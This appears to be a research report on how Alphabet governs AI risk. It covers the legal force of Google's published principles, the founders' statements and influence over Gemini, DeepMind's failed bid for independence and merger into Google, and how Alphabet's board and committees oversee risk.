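Shareholders who sue a company under US securities law for misleading them must identify a statement that was false or misleading when the company made it, and show that the statement caused them to lose money. Courts often dismiss such claims when the statement is a vague expression of virtue or ambition, on the grounds that no reasonable investor would rely on it. Lawyers call such statements puffery, and "Don't be evil" would probably qualify.

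The 2018 list was specific enough to support a better case, but only if Google had been building technology the list prohibited while denying it. Changing a policy does not make an earlier description of it false. Shareholders would also struggle to prove a loss, because a company that drops its limits on weapons gains potential customers. Even a successful claim would normally end in a payment to investors, which would not restore the promise.

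Alphabet's directors likewise describe their own *Corporate Governance Guidelines* as a flexible framework and "not as a set of binding legal obligations".

Three former Google software engineers, Rebecca Rivers, Sophie Waldman and Paul Duke, sued the company in a California court in November 2021, arguing that "Don't be evil" was part of their employment contract. WHYY reported that they had signed conduct rules containing the motto when they joined. Google fired them in November 2019, after they helped circulate a petition asking it to promise not to work with US Customs and Border Protection. The company accused them of "clear and repeated violations" of its data security policies. They denied leaking confidential documents and said Google was punishing them for pointing out its evil.

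Their lawyer, Laurie Burgess, argued that juries interpret unclear contract terms all the time. She said that if Google could dismiss people for failing to live up to the motto, the motto had to mean something. Her point about fairness is reasonable, but a jury would still have needed a workable definition of evil, and Google had removed its explanation from the code in 2018.

No court ruled on the question. Google settled with six engineers in March 2022, which ended both the contract suit and a separate case before the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers' right to organise. *Google settles with 6 engineers who alleged they faced retaliation for organizing* (O'Brien, 2022) reported that Burgess and a court filing had confirmed the deal. The labour case may have been the more serious threat to Google, because the agency did not have to decide what "evil"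 means and had already found that the company "arguably violated" federal law by dismissing the three.

Winning the contract claim would have compensated the engineers for losing their jobs, but it would not have let them veto a government contract. It could still have mattered for safety, because employees are more likely to report a dangerous product if they know they can object without being fired. The dismissals probably made staff less likely to speak up, since those who had watched the Project Maven protest succeed in 2018 saw colleagues lose their jobs after another campaign the following year.

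Google's code of conduct forbids retaliation against workers who report a possible violation. They can also take concerns about misconduct by the chief executive to a committee of Alphabet's board, anonymously if they wish. But an employee who thinks a lawful product is too risky may have no violation to report.

Members of the public have even less power to hold Google to its promises, since most neither own shares nor work for the company. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive consumers, but it would face much the same difficulty as shareholders, because Google can withdraw a promise before breaking it. A senator can write to demand an explanation, as Markey did, but that does not oblige Google to restore the old principles.

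Google's public promises have mostly helped people who were already prepared to put pressure on the company. In November 2018, employees carried signs reading "Don't be evil" when they walked out over its handling of sexual misconduct claims against executives. They could use the motto to embarrass Google without proving that it was legally binding. But since February 2025, employees who object to a weapons contract can no longer quote a current Google policy that rules it out.

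## What Page and Brin think about AI risk, and how they use their control

Google's executives can rewrite its AI Principles, and Page and Brin can outvote all other shareholders if they vote together. The founders' views on AI risk could therefore matter more than any published policy. Brin has often talked about AI in public. Page has said very little, and the best-known account of his views comes from Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Google.

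A founder's recorded words are the best evidence of what he is willing to say openly, though not always of what he believes. Company documents are reliable on titles and salaries, but Alphabet chooses what else goes into them. Reporters who talk to unnamed staff can uncover private decisions, but readers can't check those reports. A rival who was present at a conversation may still have reasons to make a founder look reckless.

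### Page before and after 2019

Page ran Google from 1998 to 2001 and again from 2011 to 2015, then led Alphabet until December 2019. In those years he talked about AI mostly as something useful. In an interview in 2000, he called it "the ultimate version of Google", a search engine that would understand everything on the web. At the TED conference in 2014, soon after Google bought DeepMind, he praised a DeepMind program that had taught itself to play video games, and imagined the same kind of intelligence organising people's schedules. Both remarks are first-hand, but they offer little evidence of how he weighs AI's dangers.

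Page has hardly spoken in public since he stepped down as chief executive, but he still attends Alphabet's board meetings. The company reports that every director attended at least 75% of their board and committee meetings in 2025, so Page attended at least six of the board's eight.

Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind until August 2026, said that Page was getting involved in more strategic ways while Brin was programming, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*. In a talk at Stanford University in December 2025, Brin said that Page finds almost every plan too modest and wants the galaxy, "not just the solar system" (transcript in Stanford eCorner's *Sergey Brin (Google & Alphabet)*, 2025).

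Both descriptions are friendly, and neither man was talking about risk. Shareholders re-elect Page to the board every year, though he has not said recently whether Alphabet should ever hold back a model.

### Musk's account of the "speciesist" argument

Musk told his story about Page under oath on April 28, 2026, in federal court in Oakland, California. He was suing OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which he had co-founded in 2015 and left in 2018.

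The conversation took place in 2015, Roytburg reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026). By Musk's account, Page predicted that AI would bring utopia, and Musk thought he was not taking the risks seriously. Musk testified that he asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived (Aaj News, *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*). When Musk called that insane, Page called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life.

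Musk had several reasons to tell the story this way. He wanted more than $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft, arguing that OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose as a non-profit. Portraying Page as frightening helped him explain why the world needed a non-profit rival to Google. Musk also acknowledged in court that xAI is a for-profit company. SpaceX, his rocket company, had recently bought xAI and planned to sell shares to the public, as Axios reported in *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

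Musk testified that Page never spoke to him again after Musk recruited the researcher Ilya Sutskever from Google to OpenAI.

OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, attributed Musk's lawsuit to "sour grapes" after he lost a power struggle. Savitt also told the jury that Musk had waited to sue until xAI was competing with OpenAI, Courthouse News reported. These criticisms concern Musk's motives for suing and don't show that he misremembered Page.

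The verdict does not help either. On May 18, after two hours, the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had filed them too late. It did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). PBS reported that Musk said he would appeal.

Musk's account has some support. TechCrunch noted in *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship* that he had told the story before, including to his biographer Walter Isaacson, so he did not invent it for the trial. The physicist Max Tegmark also wrote in his 2017 book *Life 3.0* that he heard the two men argue about AI and that Page accused Musk of being speciesist. By Tegmark's account, Page saw digital life as a natural and desirable next step in evolution and expected it to turn out well. Tegmark is not entirely neutral, since Musk had given $10 million to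 the institute Tegmark co-founded to reduce risks from AI.

The insult is therefore fairly well supported. The far more serious claim, that Page would accept human extinction, rests on Musk's word.

Someone can believe digital minds would deserve moral consideration and still want careful testing before a release. But if Page really considers human extinction acceptable, one of the two people who control Alphabet rejects the most basic aim of AI safety. Page could settle the question by giving his own account. Even then, an argument from 2015 would be weak evidence of how he would vote on a real decision in 2026.

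### Brin on whether AI is safe

Brin's views are much better documented than Page's. He discussed AI safety at some length in Alphabet's *2017 Founders' Letter*, which he signed as the company's president. He called the new wave of AI the most significant development in computing in his lifetime, and said that such powerful tools raise new questions about whether people can understand what the systems are doing "under the hood", whether the systems might manipulate people, and whether they are safe.

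He wrote that "serious thought and research" was going into these issues. In his description, safety ranged from "fears of sci-fi style sentience" to checking the performance of self-driving cars. He then named four initiatives, which Pulse Nigeria reprinted:

- "Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion", a Google post about research problems;
- DeepMind Ethics & Society, a research unit;
- PAIR, Google's People + AI Research initiative;
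- the Partnership on AI, a forum for companies and civil society groups.

People working on these projects could study or discuss a danger, but approving products was not their job. Brin promised "deep responsibility, care, and humility" without saying what Alphabet would do if a product proved unsafe. The letter is evidence that he took AI safety seriously as a subject in 2017, but not that he would give up revenue for it.

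Brin has consistently thought that nobody can predict where AI is going. At Davos in January 2017, he cited the surprising success of neural networks as evidence of how hard it is to know the limits of what is possible, and joked that he felt like "the Luddite in the room" (World Economic Forum's *An Insight, An Idea with Sergey Brin* (2017)). At Stanford almost nine years later, he said nobody knows whether intelligence has a ceiling, and noted that human evolution was slow compared with progress in AI.

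An interviewer at Stanford then asked whether people were ready for the speed of that progress. Brin answered that people were getting great use out of AI, despite "doom and gloom forecasts here and there", and that the systems are "periodically dumb enough" that people are always supervising them anyway.

That is a reasonable description of 2025 chatbots, but a poor argument that future AI will be safe. If people supervise AI because it makes obvious mistakes, they will probably supervise it less as the mistakes become rarer. Brin had just said that no one knows how capable AI could become, so he had no grounds for expecting the safeguard to last.

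On June 3, 2026, Brin gave an unscripted interview at an event held by Google DeepMind and AGI House, a Silicon Valley community for AI developers. The listing for AGI House's *Sergey Brin* (2026) includes superintelligence among the topics. Brin said he had not predicted that general models would replace specialised ones as they have. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Sergey Brin Sees A Path To AGI But Not Beyond It*, he could see Gemini reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks people can, but he could not see what would come afterwards.

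Although Brin expects to build AGI and cannot see what will follow, he does not propose slowing down in his published remarks from Stanford and AGI House, and he has told Google's staff to move faster.

### Brin's return to Google

Brin stepped down as Alphabet's president in December 2019, when Page also left his post. Fortune reported that ChatGPT's release in late 2022 inspired Brin to return. Brin himself has talked more about enjoying the work, saying that he valued having a "technical creative outlet" and that staying retired would have been a big mistake.

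By 2023 Brin was visiting the office three to four times a week. He worked with researchers, held weekly discussions of new AI research and took part in some hiring decisions, Fortune (2025) wrote, citing the Wall Street Journal. In May 2025 he told the audience at Google's developer conference that he was in the office "pretty much every day now" to work on Gemini, Jackson (2025) reported in *Google’s Co-Founder in Office ‘Pretty Much Every Day’ to Work on AI*.

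In February 2025, the New York Times reported on a memo from Brin to the staff who work on Gemini. He recommended coming to the office at least every weekday and called 60 hours a week the "sweet spot of productivity". He also told them that the final race to AGI had begun and that Google could win it if they worked harder. In other excerpts that reached the press, he complained about "nanny products" with too many filters.

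The memo is the closest thing to a direct statement of Brin's priorities inside the company, though it is public only through leaks. Chatbot filters often block harmless questions, so wanting fewer filters is different from wanting to skip tests for dangerous capabilities. Still, tired employees who believe they are in a final race are probably less likely to ask for a delay.

Brin pushed for speed again in April 2026, shortly after the AI company Anthropic previewed a powerful new model, Claude Mythos. He urged Google DeepMind to move faster at a town hall with hundreds of employees, according to one person interviewed for Reuters' *Google’s DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader*, published in August. Two people said he had urged key AI staff to commit fully to Gemini.

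One source also told Reuters that Brin had used his standing as co-founder to steer resources towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human intervention. This worries many safety researchers because a system's abilities could then grow faster than people can test them.

This serious claim comes from a single unnamed person, and Google declined to answer questions about Brin's involvement. Brin's own remarks at Stanford make it more plausible. He said that "better coding makes for better AI", and that Google uses AI for its own programming and even for ideas about algorithms. But using AI to help human researchers is a smaller step than letting it improve itself alone. Reuters did not report what safeguards came with the extra resources.

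On August 5, 2026, Google replaced Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind with his deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu. Hassabis became chair, with fewer management duties. One of the Reuters sources said that Brin backed Kavukcuoglu, but this does not establish that Brin made the appointment. Fraga (2026) reports in *Sergey Brin transforma microcozinha em centro de comando da corrida de IA* that Brin kept working with Gemini's researchers every day after the change, from a small office kitchen that had become a command centre.

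### Votes, board seats and daily work

Alphabet's 2026 proxy statement barely reflects Brin's involvement. His biography lists no executive post after December 2019 and does not mention Gemini. Alphabet calls him and Page employee directors, and each receives a salary of $1 a year and nothing for serving on the board.

Page and Brin's main financial interest in Alphabet is their shares. At the price investors paid in June 2026, Page's Class B shares would be worth about $138 billion and Brin's about $127 billion. If a safety delay cut Alphabet's share price by 10%, Page would lose roughly $14 billion on paper. He would still be one of the richest people in the world, and no one could remove him over the delay. The founders can afford such a delay better than any other investor, but they still have a financial reason to care about the share price.

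Page chairs the board's Executive Committee, whose other members are Brin and Pichai. It is the only standing committee without independent directors, and Alphabet describes it as administrative. The committee never met in 2025, but the founders did not need it to influence the company, since Brin was working on Gemini almost daily.

Page and Brin have three kinds of influence, and which one they use matters for safety. If they agree, they can vote out any director, with or without cause. This power is slow and indirect, because new directors would still have to overrule Pichai to stop a release.

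Page and Brin can act faster through their board seats, because they can question Pichai at every regular meeting. They can also sit in on the Risk and Compliance Committee, whose meetings are open to all directors. But they have only two of the board's ten votes, so they would need at least four other directors to form a majority of the full board. Those directors know that the founders control their election, so the founders' opinions probably count for more than two votes.

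The fastest way for Brin to influence Alphabet's AI is through his daily work on Gemini, and Page is not known to have a similar role. Brin can ask a team for another test or more computing power without waiting for a vote or a meeting. No published rule requires the team to agree, but few employees would refuse a co-founder with a quarter of the shareholder votes.

Because Brin's influence is informal, it is hard to hold him accountable for it. The board knows to question Pichai when he delays or releases a model. But if Brin persuades researchers to move computing power from one project to another, the directors may never hear about it, and shareholders have to rely on leaks to find out.

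### Would the founders hold back a dangerous model?

Founder control could protect a costly safety decision. If Pichai delayed a Gemini model for six months because the model could help people build biological weapons, and the share price fell by a fifth, he could probably keep his job as long as Page and Brin supported the delay.

Google has been cautious about AI under this structure before. Brin said at Stanford that the company had been "too scared" to offer chatbots to the public after its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI went ahead instead, and Google lost an early lead by hesitating. The founders' control was never in danger.

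This example only partly supports the optimistic reading. Brin said Google was scared because "chatbots say dumb things", which sounds more like fear of embarrassment than of catastrophe. He said this while explaining how Google had "messed up" by investing too little in AI, and he seems to have concluded that Google should have been bolder.

Brin drew a more careful lesson from Google Glass, the computerised spectacles he promoted in the early 2010s. He told the Stanford students that he had tried to sell Glass too soon. Once outside expectations and costs start to rise, he said, a team has to deliver by a certain time, even if the work is unfinished. He was talking about an unpolished, overly expensive gadget and did not apply the point to Gemini, though the same pressure can cut short safety tests on an AI model.

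Google can also still postpone a model. By August 2026 it had delayed its new flagship Gemini by two months, Reuters reported, even though the company was behind its rivals. It did so because the model performed worse than competitors' models in areas such as coding. So far, there is no public example of the founders using their control to protect a delay made for safety.

On a pessimistic reading, founder control removes the only people who could object to a race. If Page and Brin want Google to win, an executive who wants to slow down cannot appeal to anyone above the founders. Reuters reported that Hassabis had worked against some projects in past years that could have brought in revenue, though his allies at Google denied that he neglected the business. He gave up leadership of Google DeepMind in the same year that Brin was pressing the laboratory to go faster.

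The evidence for this reading is more recent and concerns Brin's actions: a leaked memo, a town hall, a reported push for self-improving AI and his support for Kavukcuoglu. Most of it comes from anonymous sources, none of whom said that Brin had overruled a safety objection. A company can also work faster without testing less thoroughly. Ordinary investors might have demanded the same speed, in which case founder control made less difference than it appears.

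The founders' control currently looks more likely to speed Google up than to slow it down, though that judgement is mostly about Brin. Page may agree with him, or may have private doubts that he raises at board meetings.

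## Where the AI units sit in the company, from the 2015 reorganization to Google DeepMind

Brin can work alongside Gemini's researchers every day because they belong to Google, though many of them did not until 2023. DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, was a separate Alphabet company for several years, and its founders tried to make it even more independent. How separate DeepMind was matters because a laboratory that does not answer to the people who sell products should find it easier to hold back a dangerous product.

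### How Google became a subsidiary

Page announced on August 10, 2015 that Google would get a parent company. The change took effect on October 2, according to Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2015). Alphabet began as a subsidiary of Google and had its own subsidiary, Maple Technologies. Maple merged into Google, and every Google share automatically became an Alphabet share of the same class. This left Google's shareholders owning Alphabet, which now owned Google.

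In the 2015 reorganization, each Google share, including those with ten votes, became an Alphabet share with the same number of votes, so nobody gained or lost voting power. The same eleven directors stayed on the board, and the group kept the same assets and businesses. Shareholders did not vote on the reorganization because Delaware law lets a company put a new parent company above itself without their approval.

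In the 2015 reorganization, Page became chief executive of Alphabet, Brin became its president, and Pichai took over Google. Google kept search, advertising, maps, apps, YouTube, Android and the technical infrastructure behind them (Stevens, 2015, *The ABCs of Google's Reorganization*). Businesses further from the internet, including Calico, which studies ageing, and the research lab X, moved out of Google and became Other Bets.

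In the announcement, which Alphabet reprinted in Page and Pichai's *2015 Founders' Letter*, Page said he wanted the company to be "cleaner and more accountable", with unrelated businesses running independently and Google concentrating on its main products. He also promised to publish Google's financial results separately, which would let investors see how much the more speculative projects were losing. He did not mention AI safety.

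Page's plan gave each business limited independence. Each would have its own chief executive, but Page and Brin would make sure it had a good one, set that person's pay and decide how much money the business received. This could protect a unit from interference by Google's product managers, but not by Alphabet's leaders.

### Two laboratories and their bosses

Page's announcement of the 2015 reorganization did not mention Google's two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. Google's own engineers had started Brain in 2011, and the company had bought DeepMind for about $600 million, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Google Turns Down DeepMind's Autonomy Bid*.

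| Unit and period | Its head answered to | Who paid | What it supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Brain, 2015–2023 | Pichai, through Google's research managers | Google | Search, advertising, Android and other Google products |
| DeepMind, 2015–2019 | Page, as head of Alphabet | Alphabet, within Other Bets | Long-term research, with some uses in Google products |
| DeepMind, 2019–2023 | Pichai, as head of Alphabet | Alphabet, within Other Bets until the end of 2022 | Research, with more and more work for Google |
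| Google DeepMind, since April 2023 | Pichai, as head of both companies | Alphabet, as a central cost | Gemini, and the products that use it |

The entries for DeepMind before 2023 follow from Page's plan and the posts he and Pichai held. Individual projects may have had more complicated arrangements.

Google Brain was never separate from the product business. Even before the reorganization, Pichai oversaw product management, engineering and research for Google's products, so one executive was responsible for both the researchers and the teams that wanted to use their work.

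DeepMind operated at a greater distance. It earned no revenue at first, and Alphabet kept funding it. It began earning revenue later, as it contributed work to products, including WaveNet, a system for generating speech, and features for Android phones.

Even in the early years, Google treated DeepMind's research partly as its own, although on paper it did not run DeepMind. In his half of the founders' letter, Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote that "we" had built the best AI team, and gave as an example the victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo program over the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016.

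The separation weakened in December 2019, when Page stepped down and Pichai became chief executive of Alphabet as well as Google. If DeepMind wanted to refuse a request from Google's product teams, it could no longer appeal to an Alphabet chief executive who did not also run Google. Pichai now had the final say over both laboratories, which stayed separate for another three years.

### DeepMind's attempt to gain independence

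DeepMind's founders wanted more independence than they had as an Alphabet company. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had sought, among other things, a legal structure like those non-profit groups use. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), they reasoned that a single corporation shouldn't control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, relayed their proposal for a partial spin-out, in which Alphabet would have given up part of its ownership.

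These proposals would have changed DeepMind's obligations as well as its position within Alphabet. A non-profit has no shareholders with a claim on its profits, and its directors serve its stated purpose. Directors of a non-profit DeepMind could have withheld a model because it was dangerous, without having to defend the decision as good for Alphabet. A partial spin-out would have offered weaker protection, since new investors would probably have wanted a return too.

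Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman also recruited Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, to pledge $1 billion towards taking DeepMind out of Google. Lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let DeepMind leave. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) gives this account in its summary of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*.

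Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. This gave him unusual access to one side of the negotiation, though Hassabis had an interest in how the story was told. The Journal relied on unnamed people familiar with the plans. In both accounts, DeepMind's leaders made a serious attempt and failed, though the details differ. Analytics India Magazine reported that the talks lasted two years rather than three, possibly because it counted only the final round.

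DeepMind's founders had wanted to keep a single company from controlling their technology, but Alphabet ended the negotiations in April 2021. Hassabis told DeepMind's staff on a video call that the effort was over and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review their research and its uses.

Alphabet could end the talks because it owned DeepMind outright and paid its bills. DeepMind's leaders could threaten to resign, and losing them would have hurt a company that had bought the laboratory largely for its researchers. But they could not take its code, computers or name with them, and they had no outside investors to side with them.

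Money would have been a problem even if Alphabet had agreed. Hoffman's $1 billion was a large sum for a research laboratory then, but it would cover only about three weeks of the central costs Alphabet reported in 2025. Google had also kept the group's technical infrastructure in 2015, so an independent DeepMind would have had to rent computing power from Google or find another supplier.

OpenAI began as a non-profit, but by March 2026 it was testing advertisements and projecting a loss of $14 billion for the year, Axios reported. An independent DeepMind might have faced similar financial pressure to sell its models. If it had been a non-profit, its board could still have refused to release a model, but refusing would have become harder as costs grew.

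### From Other Bets to Google DeepMind

In February 2023, before it changed the laboratory itself, Alphabet announced that it would move DeepMind out of Other Bets and count it as a corporate cost from January, because DeepMind was working more closely with the rest of the group. Pichai told analysts on Alphabet's *2022 Q4 Earnings Call* that this closer collaboration had been going on for "the past few years".

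The timing suggests that competition also played a part. BNN Bloomberg's (2023) report on the accounting change noted that Google had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in 2022. DeepMind had probably been moving closer to Google for years, but ChatGPT gave Alphabet a reason to finish the move quickly.

On April 20, 2023, Alphabet said it was combining DeepMind with Google Research's Brain team to "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". The new unit, Google DeepMind, would also count as a corporate cost, according to Alphabet's *An update on certain reporting and disclosure topics* (2023). Hassabis became its head and reported to Pichai. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, presumably also reports to Pichai.

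The merged laboratory supports far more revenue than DeepMind ever did. Alphabet reported that by early 2026, Gemini was part of all 15 Google products with at least half a billion users each. The company also sells access to its most capable models through Google One subscriptions and uses AI to attract business customers to Google Cloud. By the second quarter of 2026, more than 9 million developers were building with Google's models each month, Pichai said in Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). They and other customers processed about 22 billion tokens, or small pieces of text, per minute through Google's interfaces, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier.

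DeepMind could once publish a paper a few months late without affecting Google's sales, but if Google DeepMind delays a major version of Gemini, the Search, subscriptions and Google Cloud teams may all have to change their plans.

### What investors can see

Alphabet does not publish a budget for Google DeepMind. It reports part of its AI research spending under "Alphabet-level activities", formerly "Corporate Costs, Unallocated", according to Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information*. This line showed an operating loss of $16.8 billion in 2025, up 59% from $10.5 billion in 2024.

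Alphabet credits the revenue from products that use Gemini to Google Services and Google Cloud, but charges some of the cost of developing Gemini to the central line, so the loss does not mean that AI research was unprofitable. Google Services made an operating profit of $139.4 billion in 2025, and part of that profit depended on research charged to the central line.

According to the annual report, the central line consists mainly of three kinds of cost:

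- some of the AI research that Alphabet's businesses share, including researchers' pay and the computing used to develop its general models;
- company-wide initiatives such as philanthropy;
- shared corporate costs, such as finance, human resources and legal work, including some fines and settlements.

The same line also includes severance pay, the cost of giving up office space, and gains and losses from hedging Alphabet's revenue. The hedging loss was only $127 million in 2025, but Alphabet does not divide the rest of the line between AI research and everything else.

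Alphabet (2026) was slightly more specific in its results for the fourth quarter of 2025, saying the line "primarily" reflected shared AI research and development. The loss was $5.9 billion, more than double the loss a year earlier. If "primarily" means more than half, Alphabet spent at least $2.9 billion on that work in the quarter.

Even that minimum leaves out some of Alphabet's spending on AI. The company charges its business segments for technical infrastructure, generally based on their usage, headcount or revenue, so Google Services probably bears most of the cost of running Gemini for Search users. The cost of engineers who adapt a model for a particular product may also be counted in that product's segment.

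Comparisons over time are also unreliable. In 2023, Alphabet expected to spend between $2.4 billion and $2.8 billion on laying off staff and reducing office space, and it put most of these charges in the central line, which lost $9.2 billion that year. Because the charges inflated the 2023 total, spending on AI research probably grew faster between 2023 and 2025 than the totals suggest.

Investors lost little information about DeepMind when it left Other Bets, because that segment combined DeepMind's costs with those of Waymo and other businesses. Alphabet's accounts still don't show how much Google DeepMind spends, or how it divides the money between making models more capable and making them safer.

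### Did the separation ever protect AI research?

DeepMind's place outside Google gave it some protection. For several years it could work on games and basic science without having to cover its costs, and before December 2019 its chief executive did not answer to the head of Google. Few laboratories of its size had funders so willing to wait for returns.

That patience depended on Page and later Pichai, because nothing in the structure required Alphabet to keep DeepMind separate. Alphabet's leaders could change its budget, move it to another part of the accounts or merge it with Google Brain without a shareholder vote. By 2023, they had publicly done the last two. DeepMind is also not known to have used its position outside Google to stop a product for safety reasons.

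Separation from product teams also does not ensure safety, because a laboratory with nothing to sell can still build a dangerous system out of curiosity or ambition. DeepMind's separation could not restrain Google Brain, which could develop powerful models inside Google without DeepMind's consent.

The merger makes it easier to develop AI carefully. When two laboratories in the same group compete, each has a reason to rush, and cautious researchers in one cannot slow down the other. With a single laboratory developing Gemini, the same tests and rules can cover every version, and the laboratory's head can raise objections directly with Pichai.

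However, the merger also removed a point at which a model could be delayed. Before 2023, DeepMind had to hand over a system before Google could use it, and DeepMind's leaders could at least argue that it was not ready. Now the laboratory that tests Gemini is also responsible for delivering it on time. Google DeepMind is not one of the business segments that Alphabet judges by operating profit, but those segments need its models in order to meet their targets.

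Alphabet still keeps some AI businesses outside Google. Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that grew out of DeepMind, is in Other Bets, as is Waymo, which announced a $16 billion investment round in February 2026. Alphabet is willing to give an AI company its own management and outside investors, but it has refused to do so for DeepMind, because its main business depends on DeepMind's models.

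## How the board oversees AI risk

DeepMind's founders failed to win independence from Alphabet, so Alphabet's directors are the only people outside management with authority over Google's AI laboratory. How well they can use that authority depends on what they know about AI, what executives tell them, and whether any director is specifically assigned to ask about it.

### The ten directors

The table lists the board that shareholders re-elected in June 2026. The vote figures come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, and the last column leaves out Class B shares.

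| Director | Since | Background | Support | Estimated outside vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larry Page | 1998 | Co-founder, former chief executive | 97.9% | 93.4% |
| Sergey Brin | 1998 | Co-founder, works on Gemini | 98.0% | 93.9% |
| Sundar Pichai | 2017 | Chief executive | 98.8% | 96.3% |
| John Hennessy (chair) | 2004 | Computer scientist, former president of Stanford | 85.0% | 53.8% |
| Frances Arnold | 2019 | Chemical engineer at Caltech, Nobel laureate | 89.9% | 69.0% |
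| Marty Chávez | 2022 | Investor, former finance and technology chief at Goldman Sachs | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| John Doerr | 1999 | Venture capitalist, chair of Kleiner Perkins | 91.8% | 74.7% |
| Roger Ferguson | 2016 | Economist, former vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve | 98.5% | 95.4% |
| Ram Shriram | 1998 | Venture investor, former Amazon executive | 95.1% | 84.8% |
| Robin Washington | 2019 | President and chief operating and financial officer of Salesforce | 94.6% | 83.3% |

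Alphabet classes every director except Page, Brin and Pichai as independent. Independent directors can't be employees or have certain business ties to the company, but the classification doesn't measure how close they are to the founders. By 2026, the seven independent directors had served for an average of 15 years. Shriram joined in 1998, Doerr in 1999, and Hennessy in 2004, the year Google went public.

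Some of the seven are also connected through Stanford. Hennessy directs a scholarship programme there in a post named after the Shriram family, and Arnold advises its school of sustainability, which is named after Doerr. None of this breaks the independence rules. Long experience may make it easier for a director to challenge an executive, but people who have worked with the founders for over twenty years are probably less likely to oppose them.

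The independent directors have a lot of technical knowledge between them. Hennessy founded the chip company MIPS and won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. Arnold's laboratory uses AI to design enzymes, which should help her judge whether a model could assist in making a biological weapon. Chávez has a master's degree in computer science and a doctorate in medical information sciences. Ferguson worked at the Federal Reserve and in insurance, so he has experience of industries that have to plan for rare, very large losses.

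None of the ten director biographies in Alphabet's proxy statement mentions work on AI safety, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, and only Pichai's and Arnold's mention AI. The directors who know Gemini best are Pichai, who is responsible for building it, and Brin, who works on it himself. The independent directors can hire experts, but they would first have to realise they need a second opinion.

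### Which directors lost support

Hennessy, the chair of the board, had the weakest result of the ten, at 85.0%. His estimated share of the outside vote, 53.8%, is the lowest figure the published counts allow. If Page and Brin voted all their Class B shares for him and the other Class B holders did not vote, his support among Class A voters was about 62%. Either way, more than a third of the outside votes did not go to him.

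*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* links the dissent to long service. That explanation fits Hennessy, but not Page and Brin, who have served longer and did much better. It also doesn't fit Arnold, who joined in 2019 and had the second-weakest result.

Committee membership explains the results better. Hennessy and Arnold, who received the least support, are the only members of the Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee, which selects board candidates and reviews how the company is governed. The three directors with the next-lowest support, Doerr, Washington and Shriram, make up the committee that sets executive pay. The other five each received more than 97% support.

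Investors who dislike a company's voting structure or executive pay often vote against the directors on the relevant committee, so the protest was probably about those subjects and not about AI. Ferguson and Chávez, who both sit on the committees responsible for risk, faced almost no opposition.

A nominee who fails to win a majority must offer to resign, and the governance committee, which Hennessy chairs, considers the offer. In practice, no nominee with the founders' support can lose. Page received the lowest support of any nominee in 2025, at 80.9%, and remained on the board.

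### How a risk reaches the directors

Management assesses risks across the company once a year. Board committees discuss the risks in their own areas with executives and report to the full board "when appropriate". The full board keeps direct responsibility for some subjects, including business strategy, product innovation and data privacy.

A problem with an AI model could fit several of these categories. Suppose Google's testers found that a new version of Gemini could help an amateur break into computer networks. The finding might reach the full board as a question of product strategy, or the Risk and Compliance Committee as a legal or reputational risk. If the model threatened Google's own systems, the Audit Committee might also take an interest, because it oversees the reliability of the company's infrastructure.

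It is also possible that no director would hear about the finding before release. Neither the proxy statement nor the charters that set out the two committees' duties list any test result that executives must report to the board.

Alphabet has a more precise procedure for security incidents. Staff log each incident, and a group drawn from several departments reviews the significant ones. According to Alphabet's annual report, incidents that could be material, meaning important to investors, go to senior managers, who decide whether to disclose them. The Risk and Compliance Committee has an oversight role. Alphabet gives this detail partly because the SEC requires companies to describe how they manage cybersecurity risk.

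A similar procedure for AI would give directors a better chance of hearing about a dangerous model in time. But it would need a different test, because managers could reasonably decide that a near-disaster was not material if it cost shareholders nothing.

Alphabet's *Risk and Compliance Committee* charter allows managers with authority over risk and compliance to bypass the usual reporting chain and contact the committee personally at any time. A senior safety manager could probably use this right to warn directors about a release that Pichai favoured, but it does not extend to researchers who test models without holding such authority. The charter also provides no anonymous channel for safety concerns, although the Audit Committee must maintain one for complaints about accounting.

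### Two committees with the same three members

Until October 2025, the Audit and Compliance Committee oversaw most of Alphabet's major risks. The company then divided the work between two committees, as it had agreed to do in settling a shareholder lawsuit. The comparison below uses the new committee's charter and the older committee's charter, titled *Audit Committee*.

| | Audit Committee | Risk and Compliance Committee |
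|---|---|---|
| Main subjects | Accounts, financial risk, reliability of infrastructure | Legal, policy, reputational and operational risk; compliance with the law |
| Is AI named? | No | No |
| Are human rights named? | No | No |
| Members | Ferguson (chair), Chávez, Washington | Ferguson (chair), Chávez, Washington |
| Required meetings per year | At least 4 | At least 4 |
| Meetings in 2025 | 13 | 1 |
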